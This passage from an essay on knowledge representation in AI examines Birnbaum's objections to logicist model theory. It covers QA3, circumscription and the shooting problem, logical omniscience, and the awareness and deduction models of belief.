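Birnbaum takes his main example from QA3, a program that solved problems by proving theorems. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, explains how it worked. Suppose that an object is at place b in the starting state s, and that a robot can push it from b to c and from c to d. The user writes these facts as axioms and asks whether there is a state in which the object is at d. QA3 proves that there is, and its proof constructs the state, which in a simplified notation is:

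push(c, d, push(b, c, s))

Read from the inside out, the expression describes the robot pushing the object from b to c and then from c to d, so the proof supplies a plan.

Green and others also tried QA3 on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, discs of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever placing a disc on a smaller one. The puzzle can be put into axioms in many ways, such as with a predicate for which peg a single disc is on, or with one that describes all three pegs at once. Green reports that many of the versions people tried produced no solution. QA3 easily solved the puzzle for three discs with a version that had 13 axioms and described all three pegs at once. It generated 98 clauses (the intermediate sentences of its search), kept 25 and found the seven moves.

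QA3 also failed to write, in a reasonable amount of time, a program for sorting lists of numbers. Green himself found a correct proof by the same method, so the axioms did entail the answer. He adds in a footnote that QA3 later wrote the program from a different set of axioms.

Birnbaum concludes that "Logically equivalent ways of conceptualizing the world are not functionally equivalent." Green's experiments don't quite show this. His versions of the puzzle use different predicates, so they don't have the same models in the strict sense, even though they describe the same puzzle. But other cases do meet the strict definition. With four discs, the shortest solution takes 15 moves. Green suggests that QA3 could first solve the puzzle for three discs and store the result. It could then move the top three discs to the second peg, move the largest disc to the third peg and put the other three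 on top of it. The stored result follows from the axioms, so adding it to memory doesn't remove any models, but according to Green it makes the solution much easier to find. (He remarks that this might count as cheating, since a person tells the machine which smaller problem to solve first.)

The form of a single sentence can make just as much difference. Consider two robots, one of which stores the first of these sentences and the other the second:

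∀x (Blue(x) → Box(x)), or "everything blue is a box"

∀x (¬Box(x) → ¬Blue(x)), or "whatever is not a box is not blue"

The two sentences are true in the same interpretations. Now both robots learn Blue(a), and their only rules of inference are modus ponens and the rule that derives instances from a general sentence. The first robot derives Box(a). The second derives ¬Box(a) → ¬Blue(a) but can't go further, because modus ponens would require ¬Box(a). The example is artificial, but the restriction was common. In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how AI programs used logic, McCarthy (1987) says that many of them applied their rules in only one direction, usually so that they would run fast and draw only the conclusions their designers anticipated. He expected better methods of controlling inference to make such restrictions unnecessary.

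A logicist could reply that these failures are due to poor reasoning. If both robots had complete rules of inference and unlimited time, they would reach the same conclusions. That is true, but no real agent has unlimited time, so step 2 of the objection holds for every agent anyone will build.

Step 3 is harder to establish. Green himself argues that some ways of writing the axioms do better merely because they suit the program's method of searching for proofs. On this view, the sorting axioms already contained the answer, but QA3 searched for it in the wrong way. What an agent believes would then be separate from how readily it can apply its beliefs.

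### Categories that organise reasoning

QA3 had a related weakness when it wrote programs. Green observes that it needed information about the problem, the programming language and how the two were related. For example, an axiom that defines a sorted list is about the problem, while an axiom that gives the value of a conditional instruction is about the language. QA3 did not distinguish between them, so while searching for a proof it might try an axiom about the problem where only one about the language could help, which produced useless clauses. Green recommended that the search strategy include knowledge of when to use each kind.

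Birnbaum takes this to show that agents need categories whose purpose is to organise what they know. In logic, he argues, such a category is merely shorthand for a list of the things it covers. Suppose that a household robot has this definition, in which ↔ means "if and only if":

∀x (Hazard(x) ↔ (Knife(x) ∨ Bleach(x) ∨ Match(x)))

Once an interpretation has fixed which things are knives, bleach and matches, Hazard can stand for only one set. The definition therefore doesn't rule out any arrangement of knives, bleach and matches. The robot could replace the word with the list wherever it occurred and still draw the same conclusions about its kitchen. By this standard, Hazard is no better than a category that groups knives, pillows and teaspoons. Birnbaum calls such categories semantically "vacuous" from a logicist's point of view.

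But the robot does benefit from the category. Suppose it has ten rules about hazards, such as storing them on a high shelf and never leaving them near a stove. When the family buys drain cleaner, the robot only has to revise its definition of a hazard for all ten rules to apply. A second robot, whose rules each list knives, bleach and matches instead, would have to change all ten, even though it had the same beliefs about those three things.

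Birnbaum's argument works only for categories that are nothing more than lists. Most people who call knives and bleach "hazards" also believe that these things can injure a child, a further claim about the world. A designer can add that claim as a sentence, and the sentence will exclude models. The category is then no longer vacuous, and model theory can describe what the robot believes about hazards.

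Green's categories, however, concern the axioms themselves, not the things in the kitchen. Nilsson thinks designers can write knowledge about how to use knowledge as sentences too, in what he calls a metatheory. One such sentence might be "Axioms that define the problem do not help in choosing an instruction." It is true or false of the axioms, so it has models like any other sentence, and a machine that stores it has a belief that QA3 lacked.

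But the machine still needs a procedure for consulting and following the metatheory, and the metatheory's models don't show whether the machine has one. If we added sentences about when to consult the metatheory, the machine would need a procedure for using those too. Bobrow and Stefik agree that systems need rich metatheories, but doubt that deduction can be the whole framework for using them, because it neither produces candidate solutions nor compares their merits. McCarthy's original advice taker also kept deduction separate from the procedures that chose its premises, and Akman (1995), in a review of McCarthy's work, points out that the program's intelligence lay in those procedures rather than in the deductive routine.

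### What the painting robot gains

Nilsson's painting robot, which paints G17 only once its memory contains the sentence Box(G17), presents the issue in its simplest form:

| | Before the deduction | After the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in memory | ∀x (Blue(x) → Box(x)), Blue(G17) | The same two, and Box(G17) |
| Models | All interpretations in which everything blue is a box and G17 is blue | The same interpretations |
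| Action | The robot leaves G17 alone | The robot paints G17 green |

By Nilsson's account, the robot has therefore learned nothing new about the world. Birnbaum finds it "obviously unrealistic" to hold that inference does not change what an agent knows. He also thinks this undermines the logicists' case for storing knowledge as sentences. They recommend sentences because a machine can use them for purposes nobody foresaw. If the machine already knows everything that follows from its sentences, it has nothing left to learn about applying them, so the problem that sentences were supposed to solve disappears.

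This is unfair to Nilsson, who says that a robot's actions depend on the form of the sentences in its memory, so it must be able to rewrite them to suit the task. He also admits that storing knowledge in a form that permits many uses can slow the robot down, because it may have to try several uses before one succeeds. So he recognises the problem of applying old knowledge to new tasks, but he treats it as a search problem.

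Birnbaum replies that Nilsson concedes only the trivial point that a robot's motors respond to signals of a certain form. He thinks the important question is how the form of the sentences affects reasoning itself. The wrong form adds only two short deductions for the painting robot, but it could prevent the program QA3 from ever finding the solution.

Whether the robot *knew* that G17 was a box before the deduction is less clear than either side suggests. Someone might know that a friend's birthday is on 3 May and that today is 3 May, but not put the two together, and so not call. We might say this person knew it was the friend's birthday, because they had all the information and would have answered correctly if asked. We might also say they didn't know, since that would explain why they didn't call. The word "know" covers both having information and being ready to use it, and a set of models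 describes only the information.

Birnbaum could insist that beliefs are supposed to explain actions. If we knew only the robot's models and its aim of painting boxes, we would wrongly expect it to paint G17 immediately. To predict what it does, we also need to know which sentences are in its memory and how it reasons with them. But beliefs never explain actions by themselves. In his 1987 commentary on McDermott, Doyle points out that two agents with the same beliefs might be "intelligent or stupid, competent or comatose", depending on their motivations. Most of the conclusions an agent could validly draw are useless to it, and it can't tell from the axioms alone which are worth drawing. It also needs expectations about what each inference will lead to and preferences among the results.

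Doyle rejects the logicist view of reasoning, but his remark fits the logicists' reply to Birnbaum. If two agents can have the same beliefs and still differ this much in competence, a difference in competence doesn't prove a difference in belief, and step 3 of the objection needs further support. However, Doyle uses "knowledge" more broadly than "belief", to include an agent's preferences and plans as well as its factual information. In that sense, a set of models leaves out much of what an agent knows even if it captures everything the agent believes.

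Part of the dispute is therefore about words. However we settle it, the robot gains something from its deduction that a description by models can't capture. A logicist may choose not to call this a new belief, but will then need another theory to explain it.

### Many uses, or none in particular?

McCarthy has a different reason for separating knowledge from its use. He argues that a sentence can be true in much wider contexts than those in which any particular program is useful. People who supply a fact to a machine don't have to know how the machine works or what it will do with the fact. The sentence "the bridge is closed to lorries" might help one program plan a delivery and another explain why yesterday's delivery was late, though whoever wrote it had neither purpose in mind. An instruction telling the delivery program to turn left before the river would be of little use to the second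 program.

Birnbaum agrees that this is an advantage and that nothing else he knows of provides it as well as stored sentences do. But he accuses Nilsson of a false dichotomy. Even if we can't specify knowledge independently of *all* use, we may still be able to specify it in a way that suits *many* uses. He regards generality as one desirable property among others, and a designer may have to give up some of it for speed.

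McCarthy's argument shows that the content of a sentence shouldn't depend on one particular task, but not that the sentence would still have that content if no agent used it for anything. Similarly, a banknote's value doesn't depend on any particular purchase, and whoever prints it doesn't need to know what people will buy, but it would have no value if nobody ever used banknotes to buy anything.

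Even so, McCarthy's example raises a difficulty for Birnbaum. The two programs use the sentence about the bridge differently, and it helps both because the bridge really is closed to lorries. Truth conditions give a simple explanation of why one sentence is useful for such different tasks. An account based on use would have to find some other feature that the tasks share, or show how truth conditions arise from use. Birnbaum favours such an account, in which representations get their meaning from their causal role in reasoning, perception and action, but he doesn't develop it.

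It was unclear whether anyone could build a store of knowledge for all purposes. McCarthy's survey puts AI programs on four levels according to how fully they use logic. Even on the third, where programs store both facts and rules as logical sentences, he found that the "facts" written for one program were usually no use to another. On the fourth, general facts would have a "neutrality of purpose", so that any program could use them. In 1987 he called this level "still a goal". He also acknowledged that Green's unsuccessful experience had led researchers to more restricted uses of logic. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* likewise concedes that the axioms for toy worlds of blocks on a table all presuppose a very special situation for the reasoner.

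McCarthy even left open whether an agent's use of its symbols might affect the models themselves. Some logicists let a machine draw conclusions that need to hold only in certain preferred models, such as those with as few abnormal things as possible. McCarthy asked whether axioms about the external world are enough to pick out these models, or must also include information about the purposes of the reasoning. If they must, two machines with the same facts but different purposes could have different preferred models, and a logicist who describes their beliefs by these models would have to mention those purposes.

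Bobrow and Stefik treat use as part of knowledge, which they define as codified experience, meaning experience that someone has processed, recorded and made ready for reuse. They say a good system resembles a "conceptual coat rack" with a place for each special piece of knowledge, and the place represents the context in which to use it. They compare this to textbooks, which state principles and then set exercises, mainly so that students learn when the principles apply. This comparison is more persuasive than their definition, which can't settle the dispute because it simply makes use a part of knowledge. A student who can recite every principle in a chapter but can't solve any of the exercises hasn't learned what the chapter was supposed to teach. Hewitt made a related point about companies and other organisations, which he thought could "choke on their knowledge" if they lacked the skill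 to act on it.

Birnbaum also argues that use determines much of what agents believe. If only fidelity to the world mattered, he says, AI researchers could simply write down the latest theories of physics. Everyday beliefs about spilling, pushing and breaking differ from physics because people need them for everyday tasks. Nilsson can agree, since he tells designers to invent whatever objects make the machine perform well. But needs can explain why an agent has a belief without being part of what it believes. Sailors know more knots than most people because they need them, but a sailor's belief that a certain knot will hold is about the knot, not the sailor's needs.

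### What the objection damages

QA3 and the painting robot don't refute the constitutive claim, about what it is to believe something, because a logicist can always attribute the difference to how readily the agent applies its beliefs. It is harder to explain a case in which a technician cuts the connection between the painting robot's memory and the rest of the machine. The sentences are still there and have the same models, but they no longer affect what the robot infers or does. If models were all that mattered, the robot would still believe what it believed before. But it seems that stored sentences must have some influence on reasoning or action to be an agent's beliefs. A logicist can add this as a requirement, but the account is then no longer independent of how the agent uses its symbols.

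The descriptive claim, about stating exactly what an agent believes, holds up better. An agent's models still specify exactly how the world is according to the agent, but not which of its beliefs it can use in a task, as the robots with the two equivalent sentences about blue things show. For machines like these, a critic can instead list the stored sentences and the rules of inference, which is just as exact. But this list distinguishes even between machines that store the same information in different words, and it doesn't tell us what any of the words stand for.

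As for the design claim, Birnbaum thinks logicists insist on use-independence partly because they fear a circle. A program needs knowledge, so it seems designers must know what to write down before they can write the program. But if knowledge depends on how the program uses it, they can't write it down until they have the program. He answers that everybody already escapes this circle by successive approximation. Designers start with a rough account of the knowledge and a preliminary program, and improve the two together. Bobrow and Stefik recommend the same method, because experts often notice what they have left out only when they see a program make a stupid mistake. Doyle still wants designers to specify a system before they build it, provided they specify its preferences and plans as well as its beliefs.

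Birnbaum still wants designers to describe knowledge separately from programs. He thinks any attempt to do this completely is "probably doomed to failure", but that it is worth pretending otherwise because such attempts have taught researchers a great deal. Kirsh lists whether AI should begin with theories of what a system knows among five foundational issues on which researchers disagree. Birnbaum's answer is that it can, as long as researchers don't expect their first description to survive unchanged.

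One of Green's tricks for the Tower of Hanoi shows why designers should consider both models and use. His axiom about moves requires both the stack a disc comes from and the stack it lands on to be in the right order. Green notes that one can "cheat" by dropping the second requirement. The shorter axiom is incorrect, because it lets a player put a large disc on a small one. QA3 still gives correct solutions with it, because the program works backwards from the final position, which is legal, and the remaining requirement ensures that each earlier position it considers is legal too.

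A designer who looked only at the program's results would see nothing wrong with the shorter axiom. The mistake shows up in the axiom's models, because in some of them a large disc ends up on a small one after a permitted move. But the designer could not explain from the models alone why QA3 never makes such a move, because that depends on the direction of its search. If a colleague later changed the program to search forwards from the starting position, the same axiom would allow it to break the rules of the puzzle.

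## Can it describe an agent whose beliefs conflict or whose reasoning is limited?

The machine in the two-object example stores "everything blue is a box" and "a is blue", and these sentences have three models. Suppose its camera reports that b is a box and a minute later, in worse light, that b is not a box, and the machine stores both reports. Box(b) is false in model 1, and ¬Box(b) is false in models 2 and 3, so the stored sentences now have no model.

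If we describe an agent by a set of models, it counts as believing whatever is true in all of them. If the set is empty, no model can be an exception, so the machine counts as believing every sentence in its language, including "a is a box" and "a is not a box". The reports conflict only about b, but we can no longer learn anything about a from the description either. All inconsistent agents have the same empty set of models, so this machine also counts as having the same beliefs as one that stores only Blue(b) and ¬Blue(b) and has no information about a.

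Deduction has the same result if the rules are complete. From Box(b), a machine may infer "b is a box or a is not a box". Since it also stores ¬Box(b), it can rule out the first part and conclude that a is not a box. But if its only rules are modus ponens and the rule that derives instances from a general sentence, it can't take these steps. It will conclude that a is a box, never that a is not one, and may deal sensibly with a for years. The models of its stored sentences are therefore a poor guide to what it will do with a.

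Birnbaum considers inconsistency the main obstacle to applying model theory to minds. By model theory's standard, one bug that makes a knowledge base inconsistent leaves it "as meaningless and incoherent as gibberish", and he thinks a theory of meaning should allow for degrees of coherence. He also argues that real agents can hardly avoid conflicting beliefs. Mistakes in perception and learning produce false beliefs, which sooner or later clash with true ones, and an agent needs these clashes to discover its mistakes. The camera machine, for example, has to hold both reports at least until it decides which one to drop, and during that time the models of its beliefs don't show what it is deciding between.

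### Keeping the conflicting beliefs apart

Nilsson accepts that an agent may need theories that contradict each other. Scientists have both wave and particle theories of light, and each is useful in certain circumstances. He sees nothing in logicism that forces a designer to choose a single conceptualisation of the world. A machine could store several theories and a metatheory about which to use for which problem.

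Birnbaum, who credits the point to McDermott, asks whether the sentences in these theories are beliefs. If they are, they should have a model, but together they have none. If they aren't, Nilsson's account of belief may be correct, but beliefs then play little part in the agent's reasoning.

The dilemma assumes that all of an agent's beliefs must go into one set. Nilsson could instead give each theory its own models. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern worked out an arrangement of this kind in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, which they first published in 1985. In their logic of local reasoning, an agent has several frames of mind, each with its own set of worlds. It believes a sentence if at least one frame supports it. In symbols, let C(w) be the collection of frames that the agent has in world w, where each frame is a non-empty set of worlds. Then:

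Bφ is true in w if and only if C(w) contains a frame T such that φ is true in every world in T.

The camera machine could have two frames, one for each report:

| Frame | Models in the frame | What the machine believes in it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts "b is a box" | 2 and 3 | a is a box, b is a box |
| Accepts "b is not a box" | 1 | a is a box, b is not a box, b is not blue |

The machine now believes Box(b) and also believes ¬Box(b). It doesn't believe their conjunction, because no frame contains a world in which b both is and isn't a box. It also doesn't believe that a is not a box, so the conflict about b no longer spreads to a.

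Local reasoning uses only worlds and truth, so it extends model theory. But it doesn't determine which frame will guide the machine when someone asks it to fetch a box. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defended a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984), answered this kind of question by tying belief to action. For him, to believe something is roughly to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A person can be disposed to act one way in some situations and another way in others, and is then in two belief states at once.

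In 1982, David Lewis gave a well-known example of conflicting beliefs. He had once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different fragments of this set on different occasions, and never on all of it together. We can describe each fragment by a set of possible worlds. But Lewis's beliefs divide into these fragments because of how he used them, so a description that leaves out their use could not explain the division.

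### Qualifying every rule

At the 1987 workshop, McCarthy proposed merging the conflicting theories. According to Birnbaum, McCarthy would add to every belief in each theory the condition that the objects it concerns are not abnormal, combine the theories, and then minimise abnormality by circumscription, his technique for preferring some models to others.

McCarthy originally developed circumscription for everyday reasoning, in which new information can remove a conclusion. If you learn that your tyres have been stolen, for example, you no longer conclude that you can use your car for a trip. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise can rule out models but never add any. A logic that does allow it is called nonmonotonic. In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy gives the example of using a boat to cross a river. The boat might leak or lack oars, or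 there might be a fence down the middle of the river, and nobody could list every such obstacle in advance. Circumscription lets a reasoner assume that the only obstacles are those it has reason to believe in.

To do this, the designer replaces "all Q are P" with a qualified rule:

∀x (Q(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → P(x))

Ab(x) means that x is abnormal. A model is minimal if no other model's set of abnormal things is a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows by circumscription if it is true in all the minimal models, even if it is false in other models.

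*Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) uses the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't. If these rules had no exceptions, they would contradict each other about Nixon. Because they allow exceptions, they have two kinds of minimal model instead. In one he is a pacifist and an abnormal Republican, and in the other he is an abnormal Quaker and not a pacifist. The rules therefore leave open whether he is a pacifist, and Hanks and McDermott find it hard to imagine what else a logic could conclude.

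The same method helps the camera machine. Its sentences become "b is a box unless the first report is faulty" and "b is not a box unless the second report is faulty". At least one report must be faulty, and in a minimal model only one is. The machine still believes that a is a box, because this is true in all the minimal models. But b is a box in some of them and not in others, so the machine loses both of its opposite beliefs about b, although its models still show that one of the reports is faulty. This may well be how a camera machine *should* reason, but it is a less convincing description of someone who really does hold both beliefs.

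Birnbaum gives himself as an example of someone whose beliefs conflict. He believes that abortion should be freely available and that killing a human being is wrong except in self-defence. He reconciles these beliefs by holding that fetuses are not human beings. Yet he has qualms about whether a woman may conceive only to provide fetal tissue for transplants, and he can't explain these qualms unless some of his beliefs conflict. He admits that a logicist can always remove a particular conflict by adding qualifications, but he suspects that with enough examples the list of qualifications would become ridiculous.

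### The shooting problem

Birnbaum's main objection to McCarthy's proposal is that nobody may know which models remain after minimisation. His evidence is a short story that Hanks and McDermott expressed as axioms. In the story, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a living person, whom later writers call Fred. Readers conclude that Fred dies.

The axioms concern facts that hold in situations. An event takes one situation to the next:

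S0 → load → S1 → wait → S2 → shoot → S3

There are four axioms:

1. Fred is alive in S0.
2. After a loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, Fred is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to his being alive.
4. If a fact holds before an event, and the event is not abnormal with respect to that fact, the fact still holds afterwards.

In symbols, the fourth is:

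T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, RESULT(e, s))

Here T(f, s) means that fact f holds in situation s, RESULT(e, s) is the situation after event e, and AB(f, e, s) means that e is abnormal with respect to f in s. This axiom attempts to solve the frame problem, which is how to state what an event leaves unchanged without writing a separate axiom for every case. For example, it should let a machine infer that John is still awake after eating breakfast.

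Nothing in the axioms suggests that waiting unloads a gun. One might therefore expect minimisation to leave only models in which the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. In fact, it leaves two possibilities:

| | What the designer intends | What the axioms also allow |
|---|---|---|
| S1, after loading | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded |
| S2, after waiting | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded | Fred is alive, the gun is unloaded |
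| S3, after shooting | Fred is dead | Fred is alive |
| The only abnormality | Fred stops being alive when someone shoots | The gun stops being loaded while someone waits |

Every model of this sequence of events has at least one abnormality. The gun is loaded in S1. If it is still loaded in S2, the shooting is abnormal by axiom 3, and if it isn't, the waiting is abnormal by axiom 4. Each column of the table has exactly one abnormality, and since they are different, neither set of abnormalities contains the other. So we can't conclude whether Fred is alive or dead at the end.

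Hanks and McDermott found the same result in two other nonmonotonic logics and concluded that all three were "inherently incapable" of representing this kind of reasoning. A reviewer of their longer paper, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, replied that the axioms did not describe the problem correctly and that the conclusion was "at best, unproved". McCarthy himself had conceded in his *Draft abstract for Halpern conference on knowledge* (1985) that his use of circumscription for the frame problem "isn't quite right". In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (January 1986), he replied to an earlier report by Hanks and McDermott and suggested building definite knowledge into the defaults. For example, if night lasts until dawn, the default for night should include that fact, so that dawn doesn't count as an abnormality.

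Yoav Shoham proposed a different preference, for models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for Fred, because the shooting comes after the waiting. But suppose someone loads a gun, leaves it in a drawer for a week and then finds it empty. Shoham's preference implies that the gun became unloaded at the last possible moment, though there is no evidence that it did. Hanks and McDermott also remark that if several years had passed before the shooting, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded.

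Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that a designer can specify which abnormalities to avoid first. Hanks and McDermott doubted that this achieved much, because the designer has to know which conclusions are right before choosing the specification. They wrote that "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion" and that putting it into a circumscription axiom adds little. McCarthy thought that a later treatment by Lifschitz, based on causes, worked well for this example but would need further modification.

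According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have since found several ways to exclude the model in which the gun unloads itself. In 1989 Andrew Baker did so by changing circumscription so that it holds fixed the facts in each situation and lets the situation that an event leads to vary. Other researchers minimise changes that have no cause, which excludes the unloading because waiting doesn't cause anything. According to the entry, these causal theories are the most likely to contain something of lasting importance. So Hanks and McDermott were too pessimistic about what logicists could achieve.

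Birnbaum's worry is harder to dismiss. He argues that if experts could overlook a model of four axioms, they have little hope of knowing the models of a large knowledge base after someone has qualified all its sentences and joined them together. He says that McCarthy's proposal destroys semantics in any meaningful sense to save it in a technical one. The way researchers test their theories gives him some support. They check whether a logic reaches the right conclusion in a set of scenarios, such as the Stolen Car and the Hiding Turkey, where that conclusion is clear to any human reader. In these tests, people first judge what the conclusion should be, and then choose the minimal models accordingly.

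Circumscription is still model theory, since it only selects some of the models and doesn't specify what an agent does with them. But the agent's sentences don't determine which models it selects. Two machines could store the same four axioms and minimise differently, so that one expects Fred to die and the other has no opinion. To say which preference a machine has, we would have to look at the conclusions it draws. Even if it also stored its preference as a sentence, we would have to check that it reasons accordingly.

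### Believing everything that follows

Consistent beliefs can also cause trouble. Suppose that an agent stores these axioms of arithmetic, in which S(y) is the number after y:

x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

x × 0 = 0

x × S(y) = (x × y) + x

The axioms entail that 83 × 97 = 8,051, so 8,051 has these two factors in every model of them. If the agent's memory also contains the usual definition of a prime number, the agent counts as believing that 8,051 is not prime before it has done any arithmetic. If it looks for factors by trying the primes in order, it won't find one until its 23rd attempt, at 83, and its models are the same before and after this search.

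This is the problem of logical omniscience, in which an agent believes everything its beliefs entail. It affects Hintikka's possible-worlds account just as much, because 8,051 has the same factors in every possible world. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats omniscience as a family of problems. An agent may be unrealistically good at drawing out implications, at combining beliefs into a conjunction, or at recognising that two sentences are logically equivalent. According to the paper, a solution balances how far a theory idealises its agents against what the agents can do.

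The painting robot example raised the question of whether an agent believes what it has not yet deduced. A logicist could answer that a set of models describes the information the agent has, but this answer works less well for arithmetic. Two agents may have the same axioms, though one can list the factors of every number up to 10,000 and the other has not yet multiplied anything. The same set of models describes both, so it gives them the same mathematical beliefs and leaves out what each can calculate, which is most of what a teacher would want to know.

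Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, distinguishes an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actually holds, from its implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from them. To describe explicit belief, he replaces possible worlds with situations, in which a sentence may be true, false, neither or both. The rules for ¬ and ∨ are the same as for interpretations, so ¬φ is true in a situation whenever φ is false there, even if φ is also true. An agent explicitly believes whatever is true in every situation compatible with its explicit beliefs.

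A machine may have stored Blue(a) and Blue(a) → Box(a) without yet concluding Box(a). The conditional amounts to ¬Blue(a) ∨ Box(a). Levesque's logic allows situations where Blue(a) is both true and false, and there both stored sentences are true whether or not Box(a) is, so the machine doesn't explicitly believe Box(a). Once it deduces and stores Box(a), it can exclude the situations where Box(a) isn't true, so the deduction now changes how the logic describes the machine. The two camera reports still leave situations where Box(b) is both true and false, so the machine can believe both reports without believing that a is not a box.

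Levesque's logic extends model theory and still makes predictions. An agent that believes "p and q" also believes p, and one that believes p also believes "p or r", however long r is. Some of the predictions are wrong. "Everything blue is a box" and "whatever is not a box is not blue" are true in the same situations, so the logic assigns the same explicit beliefs to the two robots, each of which stores one of these sentences, although only one robot can deduce that a is a box. The logic's explanation is also strange. The machine fails to believe Box(a) because it hasn't done the deduction, but the logic explains the failure by a situation, compatible with the machine's beliefs, in which a both is and isn't blue.

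### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern's other repair gives the agent a set of sentences that it is aware of. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is aware of it and believes it implicitly, in Hintikka's sense. The agent with the arithmetic axioms is at first unaware of "8,051 is not prime", so it doesn't explicitly believe it. When the agent finds the factors, the sentence enters the set. The longer version, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), adds time to the logic, which could then describe how agents acquire knowledge and forget it.

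A student who is wondering whether 8,051 is prime is aware of the question in the ordinary sense of "aware". But if we put the sentence into the set for that reason, then in the model the student already believes the answer. To avoid this, we have to include only sentences whose truth the student has worked out. The set is then a record of what the student has computed, and the worlds don't determine what belongs in it.

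Adding awareness also doesn't help describe an agent with conflicting beliefs. If an agent explicitly believes both p and ¬p, both must be true in every world compatible with its beliefs, so there can be no such worlds. The agent then implicitly believes every sentence, so its explicit beliefs are exactly the sentences it is aware of, and the worlds play no part in determining them. Some versions of the logic require at least one compatible world, but they don't allow an agent to explicitly believe both p and ¬p.

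Logicians are still developing the idea. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a logic of awareness to represent explicit knowledge and which possibilities an agent cannot tell apart. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) deals with questions an agent has never considered. Someone who has never heard of the novel *Midnight's Children* has no view on whether Salman Rushdie wrote it, and hasn't even left the question open. In the worlds this person considers, "Salman Rushdie wrote *Midnight's Children*" gets a third value, neither true nor false. This describes ignorance of the novel well, but it doesn't limit the person's reasoning about other subjects. The paper uses a three-valued logic due to Stephen Kleene, in which q is true whenever p and p → q are. So a person who believes p and p → q still believes q, and everything else they can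 reach by repeating such steps.

*Knowing that you do not know everything* (2026) asks whether a theory needs a separate set for awareness at all. It treats events as sets of states. Let Ω be the set of all states, and KE the set of states in which the agent knows event E. The paper makes two assumptions:

- Truth: KE ⊆ E. The agent knows only what is the case.
- Monotonicity: if E ⊆ F, then KE ⊆ KF. An agent who knows E knows whatever E implies.

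Every event E is a subset of Ω, so monotonicity gives KE ⊆ KΩ. Together with truth, this gives:

KE ⊆ E ∩ KΩ

An agent can therefore know E only in KΩ, the set of states in which she knows anything at all. The paper drops the usual assumption that KΩ contains every state, so KΩ can serve as an awareness set without a new operator. It also proves that such an agent cannot know whether she knows everything.

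This keeps the model theory simple, but it doesn't help with 8,051. That number is composite in every state, so "8,051 is not prime" is the event Ω. By monotonicity, an agent who knows anything in a given state also knows Ω, and so knows that 8,051 is not prime. The theory can describe an agent who has no knowledge in some states, but not one who knows the axioms and hasn't yet found the factors.

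### Impossible worlds and limited rules

Hintikka himself proposed a more radical remedy in 1975: letting an agent consider impossible worlds. Before the agent with the arithmetic axioms finds the factors of 8,051, it considers some worlds in which that number is prime. It excludes those worlds when it finds that 8,051 is 83 × 97.

If any set of sentences can be an impossible world, we can describe an agent with any beliefs, even one that believes "p and q" without believing p. But then we can't predict anything beyond the beliefs we put into the description. To get predictions, we might require every world to respect simple inferences, so that a world containing p and p → q, for example, must also contain q. But long proofs consist of simple steps, so a world that contains the premises and respects each step also contains the conclusion. An agent who considers only such worlds therefore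 believes everything those steps can prove from its beliefs. To describe an agent that sees the next step but not the thousandth, a theorist has to count steps of reasoning.

Kurt Konolige's 1984 thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, starts from reasoning instead. An agent has a set of basic sentences and rules of inference, and it believes what it can derive from the sentences using the rules. The rules needn't be complete, so the model distinguishes between the two robots that store equivalent sentences about blue things, and predicts that only one of them believes that *a* is a box. It can also represent the machine with the two camera reports, provided the machine's rules don't let it derive arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction.

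Konolige proved a result that relates his model to possible-world models. The basic connection is that, in first-order logic, an agent whose rules are sound and complete believes exactly what its sentences entail. Model-theoretic belief is therefore the special case of Konolige's account in which the rules have no limits.

Konolige's agents are still idealized, because they immediately believe everything their rules could derive. If the rules include multiplication, the agent believes that 8,051 is composite before it has multiplied anything. A designer can write a step limit into the rules, but must then know how many steps the agent has time for. Konolige uses model theory to give exact conditions under which "the agent believes φ" is true, but those conditions depend on what the agent can derive, not on an interpretation of its sentences. His account is a serious challenge to the descriptive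 claim that model theory is needed to state exactly what an agent believes, because it is exact and, for agents with limited rules, more accurate than a model-theoretic account of belief.

### Prices on sentences

An agent that hasn't yet factored 8,051 may still have a reasonable opinion about whether it is prime. About one in nine numbers of that size is prime. Once the agent has checked that 8,051 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, about half of the remaining candidates are prime. The accounts so far allow the agent to believe that the number is prime, to believe that it isn't, or to have no view, but they can't represent even odds.

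By the end of the 1980s, researchers had come to prefer probability to nonmonotonic logic for many applications, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. But standard probability theory has its own form of omniscience. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and if A entails B, the probability of B must be at least that of A. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain that 8,051 is composite.

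In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an agent that improves its probabilities as it reasons. They imagine a market where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for each share, and this price represents its degree of belief in the sentence. Meanwhile, a separate process proves more and more theorems of some theory, such as arithmetic.

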